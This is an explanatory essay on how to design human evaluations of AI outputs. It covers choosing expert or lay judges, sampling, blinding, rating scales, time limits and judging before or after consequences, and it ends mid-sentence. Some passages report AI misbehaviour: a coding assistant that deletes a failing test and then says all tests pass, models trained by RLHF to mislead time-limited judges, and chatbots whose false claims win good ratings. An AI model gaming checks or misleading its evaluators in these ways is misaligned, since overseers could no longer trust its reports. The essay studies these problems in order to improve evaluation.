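In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate leading machine translation systems from an international competition. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had scored them before, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But the professionals marked individual errors in whole documents, while the crowd workers gave overall scores, so some of the difference may come from the method.

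*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of trained and general readers. Human writers and three AI models from 2024 wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the choice of judges reversed the result for writing quality. The general readers favoured the AI passages, while the trained readers strongly favoured the human ones. The odds ratios, 1.82 and 0.13, correspond to the AI winning about 57% and 27% of the comparisons.

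The trained readers also agreed with one another more about writing quality (kappa = 0.41) than the general readers did (kappa = 0.08). The general readers' preference for AI was therefore a slight overall preference among people whose opinions often conflicted.

The gap between the groups shrank when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred its passages, which won 58% of comparisons among trained readers and 70% among general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no significant difference between the groups after this training. It reduces the ratings to 90 majority verdicts per group, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues analyse individual choices, which give them a better chance of detecting a small difference.

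The trained readers had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. They may have recognised and liked the habits of writers with the same training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same group preferred the AI passages after the AI's extra training.

Another problem with more recent models is that lay judges may not notice what experts are looking for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. They studied endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. For example, if a user says that a friend cancelled dinner because she never cared, "that sounds painful" offers comfort, while "she clearly doesn't respect you" endorses the user's interpretation.

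Two raters from a professional counselling programme marked three forms of endorsement in 60 replies. They both found the same form in the same reply 30 times. A majority of the lay judges, usually about three per reply, also found it in 18 of those 30 cases, or 60%. When both trained raters found no endorsement, the lay majority also found none 86% of the time. A single lay judge's reliability (ICC) on endorsement was only 0.08, so the mean of three would reach only about 0.21.

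Chi and colleagues also told the model to reply as a friend or as a therapist. The friend's replies contained more endorsement, but lay judges rated the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The trained raters did not score helpfulness, so we don't know whether they would have disagreed.

This study gives good evidence that lay judges miss endorsement, but weaker evidence that endorsement is especially hard to see. The lay judges also caught only 67% of the cases in which the reply offered a different way of looking at the situation, and that figure falls within the 95% interval for the share of endorsement cases they caught (42% to 75%, from 30 cases). The trained raters were not a reliable standard either, with a kappa of 0.40 among themselves on endorsement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement between experts is more than a data-cleaning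 problem, and the raters' disagreement here may mean that endorsement needs a sharper definition.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with replies written by people. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 questions about empathy. In one conversation, a supporter answered that everyone wishes things were different. The experts and one of four crowd workers considered this dismissive, while the other three crowd workers thought it showed validation, encouragement or understanding.

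In a study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers with an hour of training fell short of experts on some questions but not others. On whether a reply explored the person's feelings, the workers' kappa with the experts was 0.51, against a median of 0.76 between pairs of experts. On whether it expressed warmth, the workers agreed with the experts' median rating at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowd workers does not close the gap, but these results are more mixed than that. The study also can't show how much the hour helped, because no untrained group judged the same conversations.

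### Do demographic groups explain the differences?

Lay judges also differ among themselves. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), an exploratory study in urban India, participants compared two medical chatbots called Verity and Max. On a scale from 0 (everyone preferred Max) to 1 (everyone preferred Verity), the average was 0.64 among more educated participants and 0.28 among less educated ones. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value, and one complaint was that Verity was too passive. A single average for "Indian users" would have hidden that the two groups preferred different chatbots.

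Two older datasets made such comparisons possible on a larger scale. The *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from large and varied groups of judges, including over 100 people for each of 350 conversations. The conversations were fixed, so differences between groups could not come from the inputs. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, records 1,500 people from 75 countries holding their own conversations with 21 language models, which is closer to ordinary use. But if one group rates a model lower, its members may have stricter standards or may have asked harder questions.

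Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tried to separate group differences from individual ones. They analysed four sets of ratings of online comments for offensiveness, toxicity or hate speech. Their model extends the equation behind the ICC, and a simplified version is:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \beta G_j + \gamma W_i + \delta\, G_j W_i + e_{ij}$$

As before, $a_i$ is the item's own level and $b_j$ is how strict or generous judge $j$ is. $G_j$ is a characteristic of the judge, such as age, and $W_i$ is a feature of the item, such as the number of hateful words. $\beta$ measures a difference between groups of judges that is the same for every item, while $\delta$ measures a difference that depends on what the item contains.

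The term $b_j$ matters because one person labels many items. If a strict 70-year-old labels 500 comments, a model without $b_j$ would treat those labels as 500 separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict.

In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the judges had a clear effect by itself. Earlier researchers had found demographic effects in one of these datasets, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that adding $b_j$ may explain why those effects disappeared. But some interactions remained. For example, hateful words raised older judges' ratings more than younger judges'.

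The researchers split the judges for a third dataset into two equal groups with similar demographics. Both groups had rated the same comments, but only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. A second panel with the same mix of ages, genders and countries may therefore produce a noticeably different pattern. The researchers conclude that much of the variation may come from how individuals respond to particular items, more than from group membership or the items alone.

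This conclusion needs some caution. The method deliberately shrinks weak effects towards zero, so a small but real difference between groups could vanish, and an effect might appear in only one half by chance. In the fourth dataset, the best predictors included whether a judge thought the comment should be removed, which is so close to calling it toxic that it explains very little. All the comments were ordinary social media posts, so the finding still has to be tested on AI outputs.

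Even if group membership explains little on average, it can change the result for particular items. Suppose ten people judge an output containing a coded insult, and only the one judge from the targeted group recognises it. A majority vote would pass the output by nine to one. Fleisig and colleagues object to treating such a judge as biased merely for being far from the average, because that judge may know more about the item than the others.

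### Who judges in practice

Common practice in health care is far from a full specification. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people evaluated AI answers. In 51 of them, all the judges were clinicians from a single specialty. Forty-seven studies had five judges or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Nine studies mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients, carers or students.

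Clinicians are a natural choice for checking whether a treatment is correct. But 27 of the studies also rated how understandable the answers were, and Yang and colleagues found clinicians scoring properties such as comprehensibility and empathy. A surgeon's understanding of an answer about nerve repair is little evidence that the patient would understand it. Panelists from one specialty are also more likely to share a gap in knowledge, such as about a drug that only another department prescribes.

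The review sorts evaluation methods by what the judges assessed, who they were and how they assessed it, but not by the period covered. Eight studies checked whether a chatbot repeated its answer to the same question, but the framework would still group a study of one afternoon's answers with one of six months' answers if both used the same scale and kind of judge.

### When to ask experts and when to ask the people affected

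Experts are the right judges when the verdict depends on knowledge that most users lack. In the abuse study, two researchers checked answers from four AI systems against about three authoritative sources per question. They found 86% of 268 answers wrong, incomplete or unsafe in some way. For instance, the systems advised people whose phones might contain spyware to use a virtual private network, which hides a person's internet address but does nothing against spyware already on the phone.

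Survivors' confidence in the advice did not reflect these problems. They gave Aimee, a chatbot designed for people facing abuse, the highest average confidence rating of the four, but experts judged 74% of the Aimee answers they assessed to be unsafe, the highest share for any of the four. Survivors rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the others, although this comparison included only 22 perfect answers.

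The experts could not judge everything, so the researchers asked survivors how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. One participant said that getting a separate phone plan would be hard because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it. Others mentioned money or a lack of technical skill. The survivors agreed poorly about which answers they could follow (ICC below 0.4), as we would expect if the same advice is practical for someone who lives alone but dangerous for someone who lives with the abuser. Fleisig and colleagues would count the survivors' experience as a form of expertise.

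Sometimes the people who received the support are better judges than experts or outsiders. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from recipients for part of their data. On six of nine questions, crowd workers came closer to these ratings than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers warn that both crowd workers and recipients may have scored generously out of politeness. Even so, an expert's low score cannot show that a recipient did not feel understood.

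| Question | Suitable judges |
|---|---|
| Is the advice correct, and could it cause harm? | People with the relevant training, who can check sources |
| Can people in this situation understand and follow it? | People who are or have been in that situation |
| Did the reply make someone feel understood? | The person who received it |
| Does the reply endorse the user's account of events? | Raters trained to recognise endorsement |
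| Does the output demean a particular group? | Several members of that group, with their ratings also shown separately |

When an evaluation needs more than one kind of judge, it should report each kind's verdicts separately. If experts rate an answer 1 out of 5 for safety and users rate it 5 for usefulness, the average is 3. A safe answer that nobody can follow might also average 3. The first answer should not reach users, while the second needs clearer instructions.

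## What should the judges be shown and asked?

Well-chosen judges can still give misleading judgements if they see the wrong material or answer an unclear question. The evaluator chooses the inputs, draws outputs from the system, decides what the judges see alongside each output and writes the question. Any of these choices can change the result, even if the system and the judges stay the same.

### Which inputs, and how many outputs for each?

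The inputs should come from the population that the claim is about, but a random sample of ordinary questions may contain very few of the ones that matter most. Evaluators can sample those more heavily and correct for it afterwards:

$$r = \sum_h w_h r_h$$

Here $w_h$ is the share of questions in real use that are of kind $h$, and $r_h$ is the failure rate the judges found for that kind. Suppose 10% of questions to an assistant are about medication, and judges find problems in 12% of the replies to those questions and 1% of the other replies. The overall rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.1%. An evaluator who drew half the sample from each kind and forgot the weights would report 6.5%.

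The mix of inputs also affects how reliable judges appear. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. With a 0-to-5 grading scale, the models' panel reliability (ICC) was 0.944 across all items but only 0.573 on the summaries. The students' panel reliability stayed above 0.88 on every benchmark. Someone planning to use the models to grade summaries would badly overestimate their reliability from the pooled figure.

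Because a system's answers vary, the evaluator also has to decide how many outputs to draw for each input. If a harmful reply appears with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one in $m$ independent draws is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p$ = 0.1, a single draw reveals the problem 10% of the time, ten draws 65% and twenty draws 88%.

The next decision is which of each model's answers to show the judges. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked four models one question about a page from their organisation's intranet. Each model gave 20 answers, ten to each of two phrasings. The researchers kept each model's best answer, which they picked by reading, and its worst, which was the one least similar in meaning to a reference answer. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base, chosen from a leaderboard in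 March 2024 and all long out of date.

GPT-4's two answers were both usable, while the other models' worst answers were nonsense. Luminous, for example, had produced only the letters A to E. GPT-4 came first under all four of the study's scoring methods when scores were averaged over the two answers. But if the researchers had kept only each model's best answer, GPT-4 would have come last under three methods and third under the fourth. A developer who lets users regenerate an answer until they like it might care about the best answer, while a hospital would care more about the worst.

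Neither ranking reflects how a model typically answers. A failure that occurred once in 20 draws would count for half of a model's average. Randomly chosen answers would have given a better estimate of ordinary performance.

### What can the judges see and check?

A reply may be impossible to judge without the conversation before it. "You can take another one now" is reasonable advice if the user took the last tablet eight hours ago, but may be dangerous if they took it ten minutes ago. If a system takes actions, judges may also need the record of those actions. Without it, they might not discover that a coding assistant deleted the one failing test before reporting that all tests pass.

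Evaluators often shorten long records to save reading time. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used language models to judge the work of AI agents that analyse biological data. These judges saw at most 1,200 characters of each message, command or result, and only the first and last 20,000 characters of any record longer than 40,000. A mistake in the middle of a long analysis could therefore be cut out, and human judges given the same extracts would miss it too.

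Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This text can help a judge find an error, but Zhang and Li cite research showing that it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Judges may also find a wrong answer more convincing after reading a confident argument for it. Evaluators can test for this by asking judges for a verdict on the answer alone, then showing them the reasoning and asking again.

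A reference answer makes judging quicker, but it can be wrong. In one biology benchmark of 193 questions, Zhang and Li found 22 that could be answered by computing a single statistic from the supplied data. For four of the 22, the data did not support the reference answer. In one case, the gene was missing from the files. Judges who only compare a reply with the reference answer cannot discover such errors. They need access to the data and permission to analyse it, just as judges of code need to be able to run it.

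Judges who are shown extra material also need to be told how to use it. In the study by Popp and colleagues, the judges saw the intranet text, the question and the model's answer, and many were unsure whether to assess how well the answer reproduced the text or how well it answered the question.

### Should the judges know which system they are judging?

People often hear about a system before they use it, and this can affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first read a page that described either the model they were about to use, a stronger one or a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might have read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with their model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

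Before using the model, people who had read a description of a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 4.79 for people who had read a description of a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades rose with the model's real capability. The description had no clear effect on the grades.

This is good evidence that a description affects what people think of a system. But it doesn't show that people would rate the same text differently under a different name, because the outputs varied. Everyone used the same model, but each person wrote their own prompts. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more messages, and shorter ones, than people who expected a weak model.

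Morabito and colleagues go further and conclude that users' ratings measure how well expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model itself. They found that the quality of people's work did not predict how their ratings changed during the session (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two questionnaires). Whether the model had met a person's expectations was a much better predictor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50.

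These results provide weaker support than they seem to. "It met my expectations" is another opinion about the model from the same person in the same session, so we should expect it to go with a better rating. The measure of quality was also noisy, which makes real relationships harder to detect. To check GPT-5's grades, Morabito and colleagues had three members of their laboratory score 54 submissions per task. These raters did not know which model had helped, what its user had read or what grade GPT-5 had given. The average rank correlation between two raters was only 0.30, and the correlation between GPT-5 and the raters' mean was also 0.30. For the acronyms, these correlations were 0.23 and 0.16.

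When the raters and GPT-5 graded the job applications, GPT-5 had the job advertisement but the raters had only the message. A message about the wrong skills can look excellent to someone who hasn't read the advertisement. This may partly explain why the raters' scores and GPT-5's correlated at only 0.17 on that task.

Hiding the system's name takes little effort when judges read finished outputs. Evaluators should also remove phrases in which a model identifies itself, and can ask the judges at the end to guess which system wrote each output. If the guesses are better than chance, some judges could identify the systems despite the blinding. Leaving the name visible makes sense when the question is how customers will react to a product as sold.

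### Order and length

In a side-by-side comparison, judges may favour the reply on one side. If they choose the left-hand reply 55% of the time when two replies are equally good, a system that always appears on the left will seem better than its equal. Assigning sides at random removes this advantage on average, and showing the same pair in both orders to different judges lets researchers measure it. Order can also affect ratings of single replies, since a mediocre answer may look good after three terrible ones. Popp and colleagues randomised the order of the texts, and Li and colleagues shuffled the order of both the items and the rating scales.

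Longer replies may also have an advantage. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which automated judges favoured them. Popp and colleagues' few human ratings suggest that the effect depends on what the judges are asked. Five people rated the longer of GPT-4's two answers lower for keeping to the source text (2.8 versus 4.2 out of 5) but higher for comprehensibility (4.8 versus 4.4).

To account for length, evaluators can report separate results for pairs of replies of similar length. Correcting every score for length would be a mistake, because an extra sentence could be padding or a necessary warning. If a system wins only when its reply is much longer, someone should read those replies to find out what the extra text adds.

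### Ratings, choices and scales

Popp and colleagues also tested whether the form of the question changes the result. They divided 20 people into four groups of five and gave every group the same eight texts. The first group rated each text from 1 to 5. The second answered yes, no or "I don't know" when asked whether each text met each criterion. The third compared every possible pair, and the fourth picked the best and worst from sets of four. The table gives the order of the models by total score.

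| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Yes or no | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Pairwise choice | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best and worst of four | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |

Popp and colleagues write that Mistral always came last, but it ranked second under the best-and-worst method, according to the scores in their appendix. That method reversed the order that pairwise choice gave to the last three models.

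The method may not have caused these changes. A different group of five people used each method, and the last three models were close, with average ratings of 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72. The best-and-worst group also answered only two broad questions, while the other groups answered those and eight narrower ones. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five judges per method are too few to compare the models meaningfully. GPT-4's lead is more secure, but it was also easy to find because every other model had contributed a nonsensical text.

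The differences in workload are clearer. Comparing every pair of $n$ texts takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for eight texts and 190 for twenty. The pairwise group took 61 minutes on average, and the rating group took 26. Three of the five pairwise judges found the work tedious or exhausting, and some judges began to skim. Ratings therefore suit a large set of texts, while pairwise choices are more practical for a few systems that are hard to tell apart.

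Evaluators who use ratings also have to choose a scale. Li and colleagues had twelve students each score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students could give fractional scores on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers and not how many options people should have.

The reliability of the twelve students' average rating was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale. Averaging over twelve people shrinks the differences between the scales. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single student's reliability would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

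Even so, this is weak evidence against the 0–10 scale. The six women were almost equally reliable on all three scales. The drop came from the six men, whose reliability as a panel was 0.836 on the 0–10 scale and about 0.90 on the others. One or two men using the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused it.

Agreement between the students' average and the models' average varied more, at 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 works best overall. But agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for open-ended chatbot answers, and on the 0–100 scale for judgements of whether two sentences mean the same thing. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be due to chance. Evaluators have good reason to keep the same scale throughout a comparison, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to insist on a particular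 one.

### What a transcript cannot show

Judges cannot settle some questions about a system from a single transcript, even if they see all of it and have unlimited time. Zhang and Li prove this for the question of whether an answer is grounded in the evidence the system received. By their definition, a grounded answer stays the same after irrelevant edits to the data, changes or comes with a warning if the relevant evidence is removed, and changes to match if that evidence is reversed.

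Let $E$ be the evidence, $\tau$ the full record of the system's work and $a$ its answer. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any system that produces $\tau$ and $a$ when it receives $E$.
2. Imagine a second system that does exactly the same on $E$, but behaves differently on some altered evidence $T(E)$. If the alteration reverses the evidence, the first system changes its answer accordingly and the second keeps the old one.
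3. An evaluator who sees only the work on $E$ has $\tau$, $a$ and perhaps a reference answer $c^*$. The verdict is therefore a function $M(\tau, a, c^*)$, and it must be the same for both systems because all three inputs are the same.
4. Only the first system follows the evidence, so the verdict is wrong about one of them.

Zhang and Li tested only automated evaluators, but the argument applies equally to expert panels. Transcripts can still be useful. If systems that write careful analyses usually follow the evidence, a careful analysis makes it more likely that this system does too. But the only way to find out whether they usually do is to change the evidence and see whether their conclusions change.

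Zhang and Li made such changes to 18 biology questions. One asked which of four genes marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in data from human tendons. The correct answer was PECAM1. They ran six AI agents on this question, most of them three times, for 16 runs in total.

| Data the agent received | Grounded response | Result in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | PECAM1 | All chose PECAM1 |
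| Same data, reordered and relabelled | PECAM1 | All chose PECAM1 |
| PECAM1 deleted | A different answer or a warning | All chose PECAM1, three with a warning |
| Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | Five chose PAX7, eleven chose PECAM1 |

A judge who saw only the answers from the original data would have given all 16 runs full marks, but only three responded properly to both the deletion and the swap. One agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent could reach the correct answer without using the data.

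Across the 18 questions, the three Claude models answered 95% correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were correct and also responded to both changes. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The models could evidently analyse the data, but often relied on prior knowledge of the genes.

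Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. A biologist who found PAX7 in place of PECAM1 might reasonably suspect a labelling error, and a good answer would include that suspicion. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the output included no mention of a conflict.

Changing the evidence doesn't completely remove the problem, because two systems could respond alike to every change the evaluators tried and differently to the next one. Each test rules out only some explanations of a correct answer.

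The judges also need instructions that fit the test. Zhang and Li gave an automated judge the original reference answer and asked it to score runs on swapped or otherwise reversed data. A run that followed the evidence beat one that ignored it in only 12% of comparisons, counting ties as half. When they told the judge that matching the reference answer was not enough, the figure rose to 83% on the same runs.

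### Rewriting a vague criterion

One criterion in the study by Popp and colleagues was honesty, which the instructions defined as covering correctness, adherence to the context, relevance and completeness. In interviews, 45% of the judges said they had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. Some associated honesty with emotion, and some felt they would need to know the writer's intentions. Narrower definitions also caused trouble. "Answer relevancy", for instance, was defined as how relevant the source text was to the question. Both were the same for all eight answers, so a judge who took the definition literally would have had to give every answer the same score.

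Suppose the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the assistant adds claims that the intranet page doesn't support. The instructions could then read:

> You will see a question, a source text and a reply. Mark the reply "unsupported" if it makes at least one factual claim that the source text neither states nor implies, and copy out that claim. The source text implies a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source text is true. Use only the source text, even if you know from elsewhere that a claim is correct. Ignore style, length and anything the reply leaves out. If the reply makes no factual claims, mark it "no claims". Mark every other reply "supported".

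The best Luminous answer is "supported" because it only restates the page's description of listening tests as a way to evaluate audio quality. The best Llama 2 answer is "unsupported" because it adds that the results can show which technology sounds best, which is plausible, but the page doesn't state or imply it. The five people who rated adherence to the context from 1 to 5 had instead scored the Llama 2 answer higher, at 4.4 compared with 3.8 for Luminous. The Luminous answer that consists of five letters is labelled "no claims", so it isn't counted as faithful.

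The new criterion covers less than honesty, so correctness and completeness need separate instructions. Two judges may still disagree about what the source text implies. But they copy out the claims they object to, so the evaluator can see which sentence they read differently and add an example to the instructions.

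## How long must judges look, and when should they decide?

Suppose a school announces that teachers found its AI tutor's explanations clear and correct. The teachers may have spent thirty seconds or ten minutes on each explanation. They may have judged the explanations immediately or after the pupils had sat an exam on the material. They may have read single explanations or followed the same pupils for a term. The company behind the tutor may also have replaced the model since the teachers judged it.

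A protocol has to state four periods: the time a judge spends on each item, the delay between the output and the judgement, the length of system behaviour being judged, and the dates and model version the verdict is meant to cover. "A two-week evaluation" could refer to any of these. Lengthening one doesn't make up for another being too short. For example, a judge who studies a reply for an hour on the day the system wrote it still can't know whether the advice worked.

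### Time on each item

Judges need at least enough time to read the item, and they differ widely in how long they take. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the fastest judge, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Excluding that judge changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, so the results did not depend on one person. But such a small change doesn't show whether the fast verdicts were careful, because one judge among several has little effect on an average, even when guessing.

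When texts are long, reading and comparing them seems to take most of the time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) recorded an average of 419 seconds for a simple choice between two long replies, and 455 seconds, about 9% more, when judges also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Shortening the questions will therefore save little time, and a strict time limit will mostly reduce the time judges spend reading.

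*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge under time limits. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on human preferences. The models were small and are long out of date. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing a model's answer and its argument. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it.

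Both tasks had trusted answers to check the judges against. People with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
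|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 3 minutes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, human verdicts on this task | 3 minutes | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model's training, the judges approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of its outputs, although the outputs were correct barely more often. Reduced effort does not explain the judges' errors, because the readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

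However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read them properly in the three minutes allowed. The error rates might have been much lower with half an hour, and the training might have made less difference.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, also casts doubt on the training itself. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88% of the reading examples, the model no longer had enough information to find the correct answer. The model that supplied the reward did not see the passage at all.

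Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text made a large difference. Wen and colleagues had told them that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators often lack the full text too.

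Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The error rates from that part are still good evidence of how these people judged these outputs under these limits, but weak evidence of how much ordinary training makes judging harder. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported.

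*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time participants had for a critical-thinking task. Part of the task was to assess relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and participants did better on all three with sufficient time. They were not rating AI outputs, so the result may not apply to judges who are.

Evaluators can test whether their time limit affects verdicts by giving a random sample of the items to judges with no time limit. If the verdicts of the timed and untimed judges differ more than those of two groups with the same limit, the limit is affecting the result.

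### Deciding before or after the consequences

Extra time doesn't help judges when the facts that would settle the question don't exist yet. A research idea can sound excellent and still fail as soon as somebody tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' scores for language technology ideas with other experts' scores for the finished projects. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24.

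The team gave each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, chosen at random from topics that researcher knew. The researchers spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the resulting papers and code without knowing whether a person or the AI system had supplied the idea. They scored each property from 1 to 10.

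| Property | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while those of the human ideas fell by 0.6 at most, a statistically significant difference for all four properties. The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every property, but their final deficit was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. It was significant for every property except novelty when all 181 reviews counted separately. That calculation is less trustworthy, because the four or five reviews of one paper all depend on how the same project turned out.

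Different people judged the ideas and the projects, so the experiment doesn't show that individual experts changed their minds. The first group judged proposals, and the second judged papers with results. People who judge a proposal often have to speculate about results that people who judge the finished project can look up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which sets out the experiment's reasoning step by step, attributes the gap to the ideas and the judges, and rules out changes made by the researchers who carried out the ideas.

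The early scores were also poor predictors of the later ones. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between them, and a moderately negative one for the excitement of AI ideas. Some of this weakness is to be expected, because both sets of scores contain error:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{early}}\, R_{\text{late}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation we would see without random error in the scores, and the two $R$ terms are the reliabilities of the early and late scores. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.5 even if $r_{\text{true}}$ were 1. Random error cannot make a positive correlation negative on average, but it could do so by chance in a sample of 24 AI ideas.

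In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the same people judge before and after learning the outcome. Their online experiment had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

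Half of the participants used a chatbot trained to earn good ratings at the end of the conversation, and the other half used one trained to earn good ratings after a simulated outcome. The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69. After the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. This gap of 1.06 points is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

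Liang and colleagues explain the difference by what each rating depends on. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{early}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{late}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is whether the television has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is what the purchase is worth in each case. The customer's belief after the conversation is $b(s)$, while $p(s)$ is the probability according to information that the conversation cannot influence. Suppose the purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who is 90% sure that it does values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it turns out not to, the value is −1. A false claim by the chatbot can raise $b$ but doesn't change $p$, so training on the later rating does not reward the claim.

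The second chatbot's steady average also suggests that repeating a question doesn't by itself lower ratings. But individual verdicts change even without new information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI replies three days later and preferred the same reply only 68.0% of the time. A study of late judgements therefore needs some judges who decide again without learning the consequences.

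The shopping experiment is a limited model of real consequences. The participants did not have to live with the product, and an automated judge supplied the ratings for training both chatbots. The researchers could also look up the relevant facts, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, which is impossible for a question like how a person's career would have gone if they had ignored a chatbot's advice.

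### Judging weeks of use

Someone who has used a system for weeks has seen far more of its behaviour than someone who has read one reply. Their overall impression can still be wrong, as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in a randomised trial with programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The measure was

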